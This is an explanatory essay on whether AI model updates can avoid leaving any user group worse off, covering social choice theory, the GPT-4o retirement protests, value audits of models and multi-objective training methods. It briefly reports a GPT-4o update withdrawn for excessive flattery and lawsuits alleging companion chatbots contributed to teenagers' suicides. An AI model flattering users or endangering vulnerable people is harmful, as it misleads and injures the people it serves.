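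The formula doesn't require the groups' preferences to be independent. According to *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026), it holds as long as reversing any group's favorite direction leaves the probabilities unchanged and the directions don't line up by coincidence. But in practice people are more likely to want fewer errors than more, and shared wishes like this one make agreement easier. Leroux (2023), in *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope*, proved a version of an earlier result that makes this precise. If each group's favorite direction is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the directions again don't line up by coincidence, then Wendel's figure is the lowest possible chance of a shared direction. A general leaning among users can therefore raise that chance but not lower it.

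The chance of finding a shared direction may also be lower than Wendel's formula gives. Two groups that want exactly opposite things on every subject share no direction, however many dimensions there are. A developer that has looked after its users will also have already made many of the changes that everyone likes. If it has made all of them, the default is Pareto-efficient and no shared direction remains. The formula therefore fits a new, untuned system better than one adjusted over years of feedback, although a new capability can create more changes that everyone likes.

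A large update can also hurt groups that would have welcomed a smaller one in the same direction. Group B in the earlier example wants a caution setting of 5, so it gains if the setting moves from 6 to 5 but loses if it moves from 6 to 3.

### Putting several changes into one package

Developers can create a Pareto improvement by combining changes that would each fail alone. Suppose they move from 6 to 5 on caution and also make the assistant give sources for every medical answer. Group C values the sources highly, while A and B find them a slight nuisance.

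| Change | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less caution | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sources for medical answers | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Both together | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

C would veto the first change on its own, and A and B would veto the second, but all three gain from the package because each side gives up something that matters less to it than what it gets. If the sources made A and B worse off by 1 each and C better off by only 1, the second change would cancel the effects of the first, and nobody would gain from the package.

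Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra that Morrison also uses, gives an exact test for whether some package of changes helps every group. Suppose a developer can make each change in either direction and in any small amount, with effects proportional to that amount. Then exactly one of two things is true. Either some package helps every group, or someone can assign the groups weights, none negative and at least one positive, so that each change's weighted effects add up to zero.

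If the developer can change only the caution setting, weights of 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C make the weighted effects cancel, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so no package helps everyone. Once the developer can also add sources, the weights must satisfy w_A + w_B = w_C for caution and 0.5(w_A + w_B) = 2w_C for sources. The only nonnegative weights that satisfy both are all zero, so some package helps everyone, as the table shows.

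One drawback of packages is that whoever puts one together can keep most of the gain. The developer could add advertisements that reduce each group's gain by 0.4, and every group would still be slightly better off than under the default. The groups would accept the package even though all of them would prefer it without the advertisements.

A package also protects C only if it stays intact. If the developer later drops the sources because they slow the assistant down, C is left with the lower caution it would have refused. Removing the sources would therefore have to count as a new change that C can block.

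### What counts as being worse off

So far, a number has represented how well off each group is. People disagree about what this number should measure, and whether a change passes can depend on that choice.

Someone checking whether a change leaves people worse off could look at their preferences or their interests. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the philosopher and economist Mongin (2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better for him overall. Mongin argues that the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, gets much of its appeal from a different principle, that we should do whatever raises everyone's well-being. Similarly, OpenAI's plainer answers may be good for a user who preferred the praise. A requirement that protects both preferences and interests blocks more changes than one that protects only one of them.

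The tester also has to decide whether a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. Suppose an update makes answers more accurate but slower. A user might happily accept that trade, but a test that checks accuracy and speed separately would record a loss. Separate checks also make a change much less likely to pass. If 20 groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing, the chance that nobody loses is 82 percent. If the tester checks ten measures for each group, and each measure has the same independent chance of falling, the chance that none falls is 13 percent.

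People may also mind how the system treats others. Suppose a developer lets adults switch on explicit fiction for themselves, which pleases group A and leaves the answers group C receives unchanged. This is a Pareto improvement if only a person's own treatment counts, but not if C's dislike of what A reads counts as well, because C is then worse off. Letting users choose their own settings is often the easiest way to avoid a conflict, but it stops working when people can object to each other's choices.

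*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel famous for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

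| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude chooses nobody, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd chooses to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and this shared preference rules out the only remaining outcome, Lewd reading it.

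Some critics answer that the two could sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. That would satisfy both, but Prude would have a reason to put the book down as soon as Lewd stopped watching. Sen thought it might be better to limit the Pareto principle, or for people to learn to respect each other's personal choices.

One way to limit this problem is to leave some preferences out of the count. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses this as "laundering preferences" and considers antisocial and altruistic preferences, political and moral ones, and personal preferences that rest on a view about other people. For example, if C's distaste for A's reading doesn't count, A can have the new setting.

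It is hard to decide which effects should count as making someone worse off. A woman whose former partner uses an assistant to track her down is worse off, even though the assistant never answered her. A teacher is worse off if the assistant does the whole class's homework. In both cases, someone else's conversations affect the person's own life, so a test that looked only at each user's own conversations would miss the harm. C's distaste is different because it would exist even if A's reading had no effect on C's life. A serious moral objection may not depend on such an effect either, for example when someone objects to an assistant giving advice on cruel ways to keep animals. A test that excludes all such objections will be easier to pass, but some people will think it leaves out things that matter.

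### Expected and actual results

Most updates carry some risk for everyone. Suppose an update gives each of 1,000 users a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 10. Each user's expected gain is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so the update is a Pareto improvement in expectation, or what economists call an "ex ante" Pareto improvement. It is an "ex post" Pareto improvement only if nobody actually loses, and if the risks are independent, the chance of that is only 0.004 percent.

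Requiring that nobody actually end up worse off would block almost every change. Requiring only that nobody be worse off in expectation seems more practical, but it would still block changes with predictable losers. *Everyone Gains*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, argues that real changes always have some highly predictable losers as well as random ones. Even a change that eventually benefits everyone still alive may hurt people who die before then. In AI, someone who needs an assistant for only a month may suffer from a new model's faults and leave before the developer fixes them.

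Which losses are foreseeable depends on how much the tester knows. If it knows only that 1 percent of users will lose, all 1,000 users have the same expected gain of 0.89. If better testing shows which ten users will lose, those ten have an expected result of −10, and the same update fails the requirement. A developer can therefore meet the expected version of the requirement more easily by testing less. Preventing this would require a rule on how thoroughly developers must check for users who would lose.

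### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose a developer asks its users whether the assistant should start giving opinions on disputed moral questions. Groups A and C hold opposing views, but both say yes because each expects the assistant to agree with it. Everyone has agreed to the change, but at least one group will be disappointed.

In an essay he wrote in 1997, Mongin called agreement that rests on contradictory reasons "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two countries that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In Mongin's own example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some dislike the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love that way of life and expect too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the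 bridge, because their reasons contradict each other.

The harm can be large. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, each get 0 if nothing changes. A reform will give one of them 30 and the other −70, depending on events that nobody can predict. If each is 80 percent sure of getting the 30, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so both vote for the reform even though one of them is certain to lose 70.

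Kurata and Nakamura use these numbers to show that a similar problem can arise between people with the same beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the probability of the events that favor Ann could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform looks better to her at 80 percent. Bob won't say so either, because the reform looks better to him at 20 percent. If society had to withhold this judgment whenever both of them do, it would have to withhold it here, even though the average of their expected results from the reform is −20 at every probability. Kurata and Nakamura therefore propose that society follow such agreement only where people want the same outcomes.

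A defender of unanimity could reasonably reply that people have a right to act on their own beliefs, including wrong ones, and that their consent makes a change acceptable. But this doesn't show that a unanimous vote is evidence that nobody will be worse off. In the moral opinions example, a developer could reduce the problem by showing both groups sample answers from the trained model before they vote.

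Mongin considered a repair under which unanimous preferences count only if people also agree about the probabilities and about how good the outcomes are. He showed that people can agree about probabilities and still be wrong in a way an outsider can detect. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will expect the other to have drawn a black one, and so will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

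*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) reports that Mongin and Marcus Pivato later named this problem "complementary ignorance". It could easily arise with an AI update. Suppose each of ten user groups has seen the new model make one strange mistake and takes it for a fluke. All ten approve the release, but a developer that has seen all ten reports knows the mistakes are common. In Mongin's example, the false agreement disappears once the two people hear each other's answers. A developer could likewise share all the reports with every group before asking for consent.

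Even slight differences in what people find most plausible cause trouble for a planner who wants one consistent ranking of all possible policies. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others, and a planner who judges in the same way. He proves that if people's tastes are diverse enough and the planner's ranking follows every unanimous preference, the planner must give at least one person's wishes no weight unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. The result still allows unanimous votes on single changes, but it means that nobody can follow unanimity across every possible policy and still take everyone into account.

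### A policy that settles bets

Disagreement about the future can also make a deal more attractive. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied a system that serves several people or organizations, called its *principals*. The principals agree on the system's policy in advance but have different beliefs about what it will observe.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy beforehand, although one of them will end up with nothing.

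A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights could not offer them this deal. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal in the principals' own eyes only if the weights shift as the system learns. Principal j's weight at any point is proportional to

w_j × P_j(o),

where w_j is the starting weight and P_j(o) is the probability that this principal's beliefs gave in advance to what the system has observed, given the system's own actions. The system then chooses whatever does most for the principals under these weights, judging each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs.

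Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice had assigned this a probability of 90 percent and Bob 10 percent, so her share of the total weight rises from 50 to 90 percent. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If they had assigned probabilities of 60 and 40 percent instead, giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have split it.

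Small disagreements still add up over time. If Alice assigns 60 percent probability to each observation that occurs and Bob assigns it 40 percent, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. If they start with equal weights, the ratio is about 58 to 1 after ten observations, and Alice has 98 percent of the weight. The weights don't change when principals have the same beliefs.

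Critch and Russell hope this will make shared systems more appealing, so that countries might agree to own a powerful AI system together instead of racing to build their own. For a mass-market assistant, such a policy would shift influence toward the users who predict best, who may just have more information. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Millions of users don't know each other's beliefs, and some would change their minds if they did, so part of their agreement in advance might be spurious in Mongin's sense.

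Critch and Russell note that principals must also remain willing to uphold a contract after its implicit bets are settled. Once Bob sees that the cake is red, the policy he accepted gives him nothing, and he would much rather split the cake. If changing the policy requires everyone's consent, Alice can block the switch.

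## Who lost when deployed AI systems changed

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the main model in ChatGPT, and thousands of users protested that they had lost something they valued. Several researchers have since studied what these users wrote, and others have tested the models. Their work shows what people can lose when a shared AI system changes, and how hard it is to count the people who lost something.

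### From replacement to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Petitions and farewell messages appeared within hours, many with the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

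These users did not get quite the same service back. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. GPT-4o had also changed while it was the standard model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. So people who wanted GPT-4o back may not all have wanted the same version.

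OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had previously restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models and add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

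Outside developers kept some access, but they lost the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on February 17. OpenAI set October 23 as the end date for the oldest version, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign. Supporters were still active that month, and one proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. The remaining versions will shut down on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

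The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, for example, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who had the choice. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week would also be counted on only one day in seven. But some of those who still chose it may have done so from habit and lost little when it was removed.

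In August 2025, OpenAI added GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, two changes it could have made separately. If it had only added GPT-5, people who preferred GPT-4o could have kept using it, and almost nobody would have had a reason to protest. But running an old model takes computing power and staff time, and OpenAI wanted to focus on newer models. Keeping GPT-4o could therefore have meant fewer improvements for other users.

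### What the protesters had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers labeled all of them. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Each figure includes the 6 percent that expressed both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Another had named it Rui and felt that no other model could be Rui.

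Many people also objected to losing the choice. Among posts that mentioned this, 28 percent used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The share reached 52 percent in posts with words such as "forced", although there were only 31 of these. Posts expressed grief about equally often whether or not they mentioned choice. Lai measured this with word lists, which can show that ideas appeared together but not that one caused the other.

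A Pareto test that compares only the old and new models' answers will miss part of people's loss if they mind how a developer makes a change. A user could find GPT-5's answers better and still feel wronged because OpenAI took away the alternative overnight. The unanimity procedure would count this objection.

Wu studied the campaign over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages. An AI model sorted the posts by the reasons and demands they contained. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons per post.

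| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a history of working together | 11% |

In 46 percent of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and in 42 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 1 percent included a request for money or another remedy for the user's loss. These shares are rough because Wu has so far checked only how the AI models sorted reasons, not demands. For that check, Wu compared the models with one human reader on 200 posts, and their agreement was moderate to good.

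People's descriptions of the loss also varied by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, labeled 150 posts from the first two days after the change and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito suggests this is because Japanese culture encourages people to see themselves through their relationships. But the samples were small, and the Japanese speakers who posted may have used GPT-4o differently. If the difference is real, a developer that looked only at the average across languages could miss a group that lost much more than the rest.

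### Why posts cannot show how many people lost

The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, but nobody knows what share of the people who lost something posted about it. If each account belonged to a different person who had really lost something, the total number of losers would be about 63,000 if one in ten posted and about 63 million if one in 10,000 did.

The hashtag also attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, and those who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use it. The figure for attachment is a share of posts, which may differ from the share of protesters who felt attached. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts in Lai's collection, so a few very attached users could have raised the figure substantially.

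The posts are still enough to show that the change was not a Pareto improvement, because that takes only one person who really was worse off. They are much less useful for a near-unanimity rule. A nine-tenths threshold requires knowing whether more than a tenth of users object, and a developer would have to ask a random sample of users to find out, including people who never post and people who have left.

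### When people feel a loss that a test does not find

A common complaint was that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each script had ten user messages, and they ran it five times on each of three OpenAI models, which gave 2,100 answers. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six scales, including these three:

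| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted average of all six scales | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a script where a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 on advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

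Checking each scale separately would show a loss in advice safety when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4o. The weighted average shows no clear change with Keeman and Keeman's weights of 30 percent for crisis detection and 20 percent for advice safety, but GPT-4o would score slightly higher if those weights were 15 and 35 percent.

The empathy result is weaker evidence against the protesters than it looks. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room to show that one was better. Nobody has yet checked the AI judge against human experts, and one of the two authors founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The authors also tested GPT-5-mini through the developer API, while the protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the models they used in ChatGPT.

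Even a perfect measure of empathy might have failed to capture what people lost, because every test conversation started with no history between user and model. Many protesters had used GPT-4o for months and knew its habits and humor, so they could lose something familiar even if the replacement was just as empathetic.

Some users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes gave unusually moving answers, and that people remembered these and forgot the ordinary ones. They did not test this explanation. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but it did not gain a similar following, which they attribute to few ordinary users having talked to it.

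A person's distress is real even if it rests on a mistake about the model. Someone who wrongly believes that the new model is colder may still stop confiding in it and feel lonelier. To measure well-being, evaluators would have to ask users how they are doing as well as score the model's answers. Asking is not enough on its own, because a teenager whose assistant failed to detect a crisis may never know that a newer model would have detected it. That teenager gains from the change but has no reason to post about it.

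The same problem is harder to avoid when a company restricts a service to protect people. Keeman and Keeman mention that Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, barred users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Teenagers who had enjoyed the service without coming to harm knew they had lost it, but those the ban saved from harm cannot know that it saved them. A unanimity rule or a Pareto test would have blocked the ban if even one teenager was better off with the chatbots, however many others the chatbots endangered.

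### Which values people and models put first

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, compared AI models with the public more directly. They gave 1,649 US adults ten scenarios, each of which set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, equity and autonomy (letting users decide for themselves). In one scenario, a user with little savings wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can write it at once, which counts as autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and options, which counts as helpfulness.

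Each person saw every scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The weight a person gave to a value was the share of their consistent choices that favored it. Mitic and colleagues put the same scenarios to 27 models in 21 wordings and kept the 23 models that answered most consistently.

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Average change in models' weight, oldest to newest version |
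|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 33% | 9 | +0.052 |
| Honesty | 23% | 7 | −0.043 |
| Autonomy | 19% | 0 | −0.042 |
| Helpfulness | 18% | 0 | +0.002 |
| Equity | 8% | 7 | +0.031 |

About 37 percent of people therefore had a leading value that none of the 23 models put first. The last column comes from six model families with more than one version. The weight on autonomy fell by 0.13 in Google's Gemini, 0.09 in DeepSeek, 0.08 in OpenAI's GPT, 0.04 in Meta's Llama and 0.01 in Anthropic's Claude, and rose by 0.09 in xAI's Grok. Claude's fall is too small to distinguish from noise, and the audit covered only two versions each of Grok and DeepSeek.

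Mitic and colleagues took all the versions in order and estimate that trends in values this consistent would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. The figure rises to 18 percent if every model family counts equally, including the two with only two versions. The audit went up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have released newer models since.

Giving less weight to autonomy sometimes matches what most people want. In the resignation scenario, 64 percent of people with a consistent choice wanted the assistant to go through the options first, and the newest version in each family always did. A developer that moved its model this way would please the majority and disappoint the other 36 percent. In another scenario, someone wants a satirical sketch that exaggerates stereotypes about men. Most people (74 percent) wanted the assistant to write it as requested, but the newest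 versions chose this only 22 percent of the time.

Mitic and colleagues estimate how well a model suits a person by multiplying the person's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and adding up the results:

fit = p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2 + … + p_5 m_5,

where p_k is the person's weight on value k and m_k is the model's. Between the oldest and newest GPT versions in the audit, the weight on safety rose by 0.163 and on equity by 0.037, while helpfulness fell by 0.026, autonomy by 0.076 and honesty by 0.097. Suppose one person gives safety a weight of 0.4 and the other four values 0.15 each, and another does the same with autonomy in first place. The first person's fit improves by about 0.041, and the second person's gets worse by about 0.019.

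By this measure, almost any change leaves someone worse off. A model's weights on the five values always add up to 1, so if one rises, another must fall, and anyone who leans toward the falling value in this way loses. If the users include one such person for each value, no change in the weights can be a Pareto improvement.

The audit's design partly explains this result. An update can make a model both more honest and more helpful, for example by teaching it more medicine, but a scenario that forces a choice between the two cannot measure that improvement. The formula can therefore show that a model's priorities have moved away from some people's, but not that those people are worse off overall.

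Participants also judged which answer was "better AI behavior", but they did not use the models or report whether a new version had helped or hurt them. They all lived in the United States and took part through a paid online panel, and the study used only one scenario for each pair of values. The audit covered how models behave without special instructions from the user, so it leaves out people who could get more autonomy by asking for it.

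Whether people can switch systems also matters. The newest GPT and Gemini versions in the audit gave autonomy no weight, while Grok 4 gave it 0.158, among the highest of the 23 models. A GPT user who cared most about autonomy could move to Grok, but would lose whatever else they liked about GPT. Grok 4 also favored autonomy in 15 of 37 consistent answers to the two high-stakes scenarios, one of which involved a long-range drone that could carry medical supplies or a much more dangerous payload.

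## Testing and training updates so that no group loses

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it learned from people's protests what they had lost. A developer can look for losses earlier. During training, it can change the model only in directions that help every group. Before release, it can compare the new model with the old one, and keep the old one unless every group does at least as well with the new one.

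### A direction that helps every group

Training changes a model's adjustable numbers in many small steps. At each step, the developer can calculate a *gradient* for each group, an arrow g_i that points toward the change that would help the group fastest. The arrow is longer when the group would gain faster. As with the favorite directions earlier, a small step v helps group i if g_i · v is positive, but here the product also approximates the size of the gain.

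*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) showed how to find such a step whenever one exists. The algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the arrows, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the *convex hull* of the arrows. If the shortest average is zero, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it moves the model a little way along that average.

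Suppose a developer can make an assistant answer medical questions more directly and cite more sources. Nurses want directness and don't care about sources, so their arrow is (1, 0). Parents want sources and slightly dislike directness, so theirs is (−0.5, 1). The shortest weighted average of the two arrows is about (0.31, 0.46), with a weight of 0.54 on the nurses and 0.46 on the parents. If the developer changes the assistant in that direction, nurses gain at a rate of 1 × 0.31 + 0 × 0.46 = 0.31, and parents gain at −0.5 × 0.31 + 1 × 0.46, or about 0.31. If the developer instead weighted the arrows by group size, and 90 percent of these users were nurses, the average would be (0.85, 0.1), and nurses would gain at a rate of 0.85 while parents lost at a rate of 0.33.

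To see why the shortest average works, call it w. If some group's arrow g had g · w smaller than w · w, moving from w slightly toward g would give an even shorter average, which is impossible. Every group therefore gains at least w · w, which is positive unless w is zero. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) gives a proof. Groups with some weight in the average gain exactly w · w, which is why the nurses and the parents gain equally.

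Suppose a third group dislikes both changes and has the arrow (−1, −2). With weights of 0.4 for the nurses, 0.4 for the parents and 0.2 for the third group, the arrows average to zero. By Gordan's theorem, no direction helps all three groups, and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm can also stop while a Pareto improvement is still available, because it searches only for steps that help every group. A Pareto improvement has to help only one group, as long as it hurts none. If the arrows are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), a step of (0, 1) helps the third group and doesn't affect the other two. But the first two arrows average to zero, so the algorithm finds no step and stops.

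Désidéri's 2009 report *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* describes this kind of search as a cooperative phase in which every criterion improves. When that phase ends, a designer can stop or begin a competitive phase. A developer bound by a strict Pareto requirement would have to stop.

The choice of units affects how the algorithm divides the gain, though not whether a step helps everyone. If the developer measured the parents' well-being in units a tenth of the size, their arrow would become (−5, 10). For a step of length 1, the nurses would then gain 0.86 instead of 0.55, and the parents, in the original units, would gain 0.09 instead of 0.55. A developer choosing among several Pareto improvements therefore has to compare one group's well-being with another's.

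### Multiple-gradient descent in language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, used this approach to make Mistral-7B, a small open language model, both more helpful and less harmful. Each goal had its own *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's judgments to score answers. On one of their two datasets, the average scores were:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
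|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Li and colleagues' version | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training for one goal alone made the model much worse at the other, while both versions of multiple-gradient descent improved it at both goals. The same happened on the second dataset. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated gradients only for the model's last layer, so the mathematical guarantee did not cover the whole model.

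Li and colleagues changed the algorithm to make all the arrows equally long first, because otherwise the shortest arrow has too much influence on the result. A group that already has nearly everything it wants has a short arrow. If one group's arrow is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 0.01), the shortest average is about (0.0001, 0.01), so the model moves almost entirely toward the second group, which has little left to gain.

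In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) show that the original algorithm can get stuck even when two goals have the same best solution. In their small test problem, it stopped making progress once it had nearly met one goal. Their version, which also accounts for how far each goal is from being met, reached the shared solution in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for fixed equal weights.

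They then trained Gemma-2-2b, another small open model, on four qualities of an answer and had an AI judge compare its answers with good reference answers. The model's net win rate, its wins minus its losses, rose by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on each quality, but only the gains in helpfulness and in following instructions were statistically significant. Training with fixed, equal weights on the four qualities also raised all four rates, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, so the qualities probably conflicted very little. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about protecting a minority whose wishes conflict with everyone else's.

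*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested nine existing methods, including Désidéri's, for training small models to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one method failed to learn, and the other eight made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods, including Désidéri's, improved all three. The Qwen2.5 models may still have ended more accurate than they started, but part of their training made them less accurate. Désidéri's guarantee doesn't rule this out because it assumes very small steps and exact gradients, while real training uses larger steps and estimated gradients.

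Lu and Jiang attribute the losses to how each quality relates to the combined score that training raises. A quality improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to have a lot of that quality. Suppose a model gives either a correct long answer or a wrong short one, and the combined score counts accuracy for 40 percent and brevity for 60. The wrong answer scores higher, so training makes it more common. Lu and Jiang's method gives a quality more weight when the link between that quality and the combined score becomes too weak. On a set of math problems, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points with this method, compared with 14.9 with fixed weights.

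Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately relax the protection in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They consider Désidéri's algorithm too conservative and too slow for large models, and object that it may end at a compromise nobody asked for. Their method starts from the average given by the user's chosen weights and corrects it toward the goals that are doing badly, but no goal can count for more in the correction than its chosen weight. If the goals were groups of people and the weights were their sizes, this would limit how much the correction could favor a small group.

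*Beyond Compromise* (2026) goes further and accepts a training step that harms one preference if most of the others gain a lot, because refusing every such step can stall training. A developer could combine this with a Pareto requirement by applying the requirement only to the version it wants to release. Nobody uses the half-trained versions, so a group that loses in the middle of training and recovers by the end has lost nothing.

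The goals in all these experiments are qualities such as helpfulness or brevity. Replacing them with groups of people would require separate preference data for each group and a separate gradient calculation for each group at every training step. This is practical for five groups but would take a great deal of data and computation for 1,000.

### When training misses what everyone wants

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and its training rewards it for giving the preferred answer a higher score. If everyone prefers one answer to another, it should surely score that answer higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in 2024 that it may do the opposite. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a smaller example of what goes wrong, with one person and three answers. With numbers filled in, and calling the two features of an answer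 thoroughness and sourcing, it looks like this:

| Answer | Thoroughness | Sourcing | Person's score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The person multiplies thoroughness by 0.5 and sourcing by 1, and so prefers a to c and c to b. The reward model also has one weight for each feature, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. The weights that best fit the person's three choices are about 1 for thoroughness and 0.004 for sourcing. With these weights, the reward model scores b above c, although the only person it learned from prefers c.

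Training adds up an error of log(1 + e^(−d)) for each pair, where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Scaled to fit the limit, the person's own weights are 0.45 and 0.89 and give a total error of 1.68 over the three pairs. The reward model's weights get one pair wrong but give a total error of only 1.32. Answer a differs a lot from the other two in thoroughness, so a heavy weight on thoroughness reduces the error on each pair that includes a by about 0.18. Answers b and c are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds less than 0.01.

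Without the limit on its weights, the reward model could make both weights larger and get all three pairs right. Real reward models often have no explicit limit, but disagreement between people can have the same effect. If one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, a large difference between the two scores produces a large error for one of them, so training keeps the difference small.

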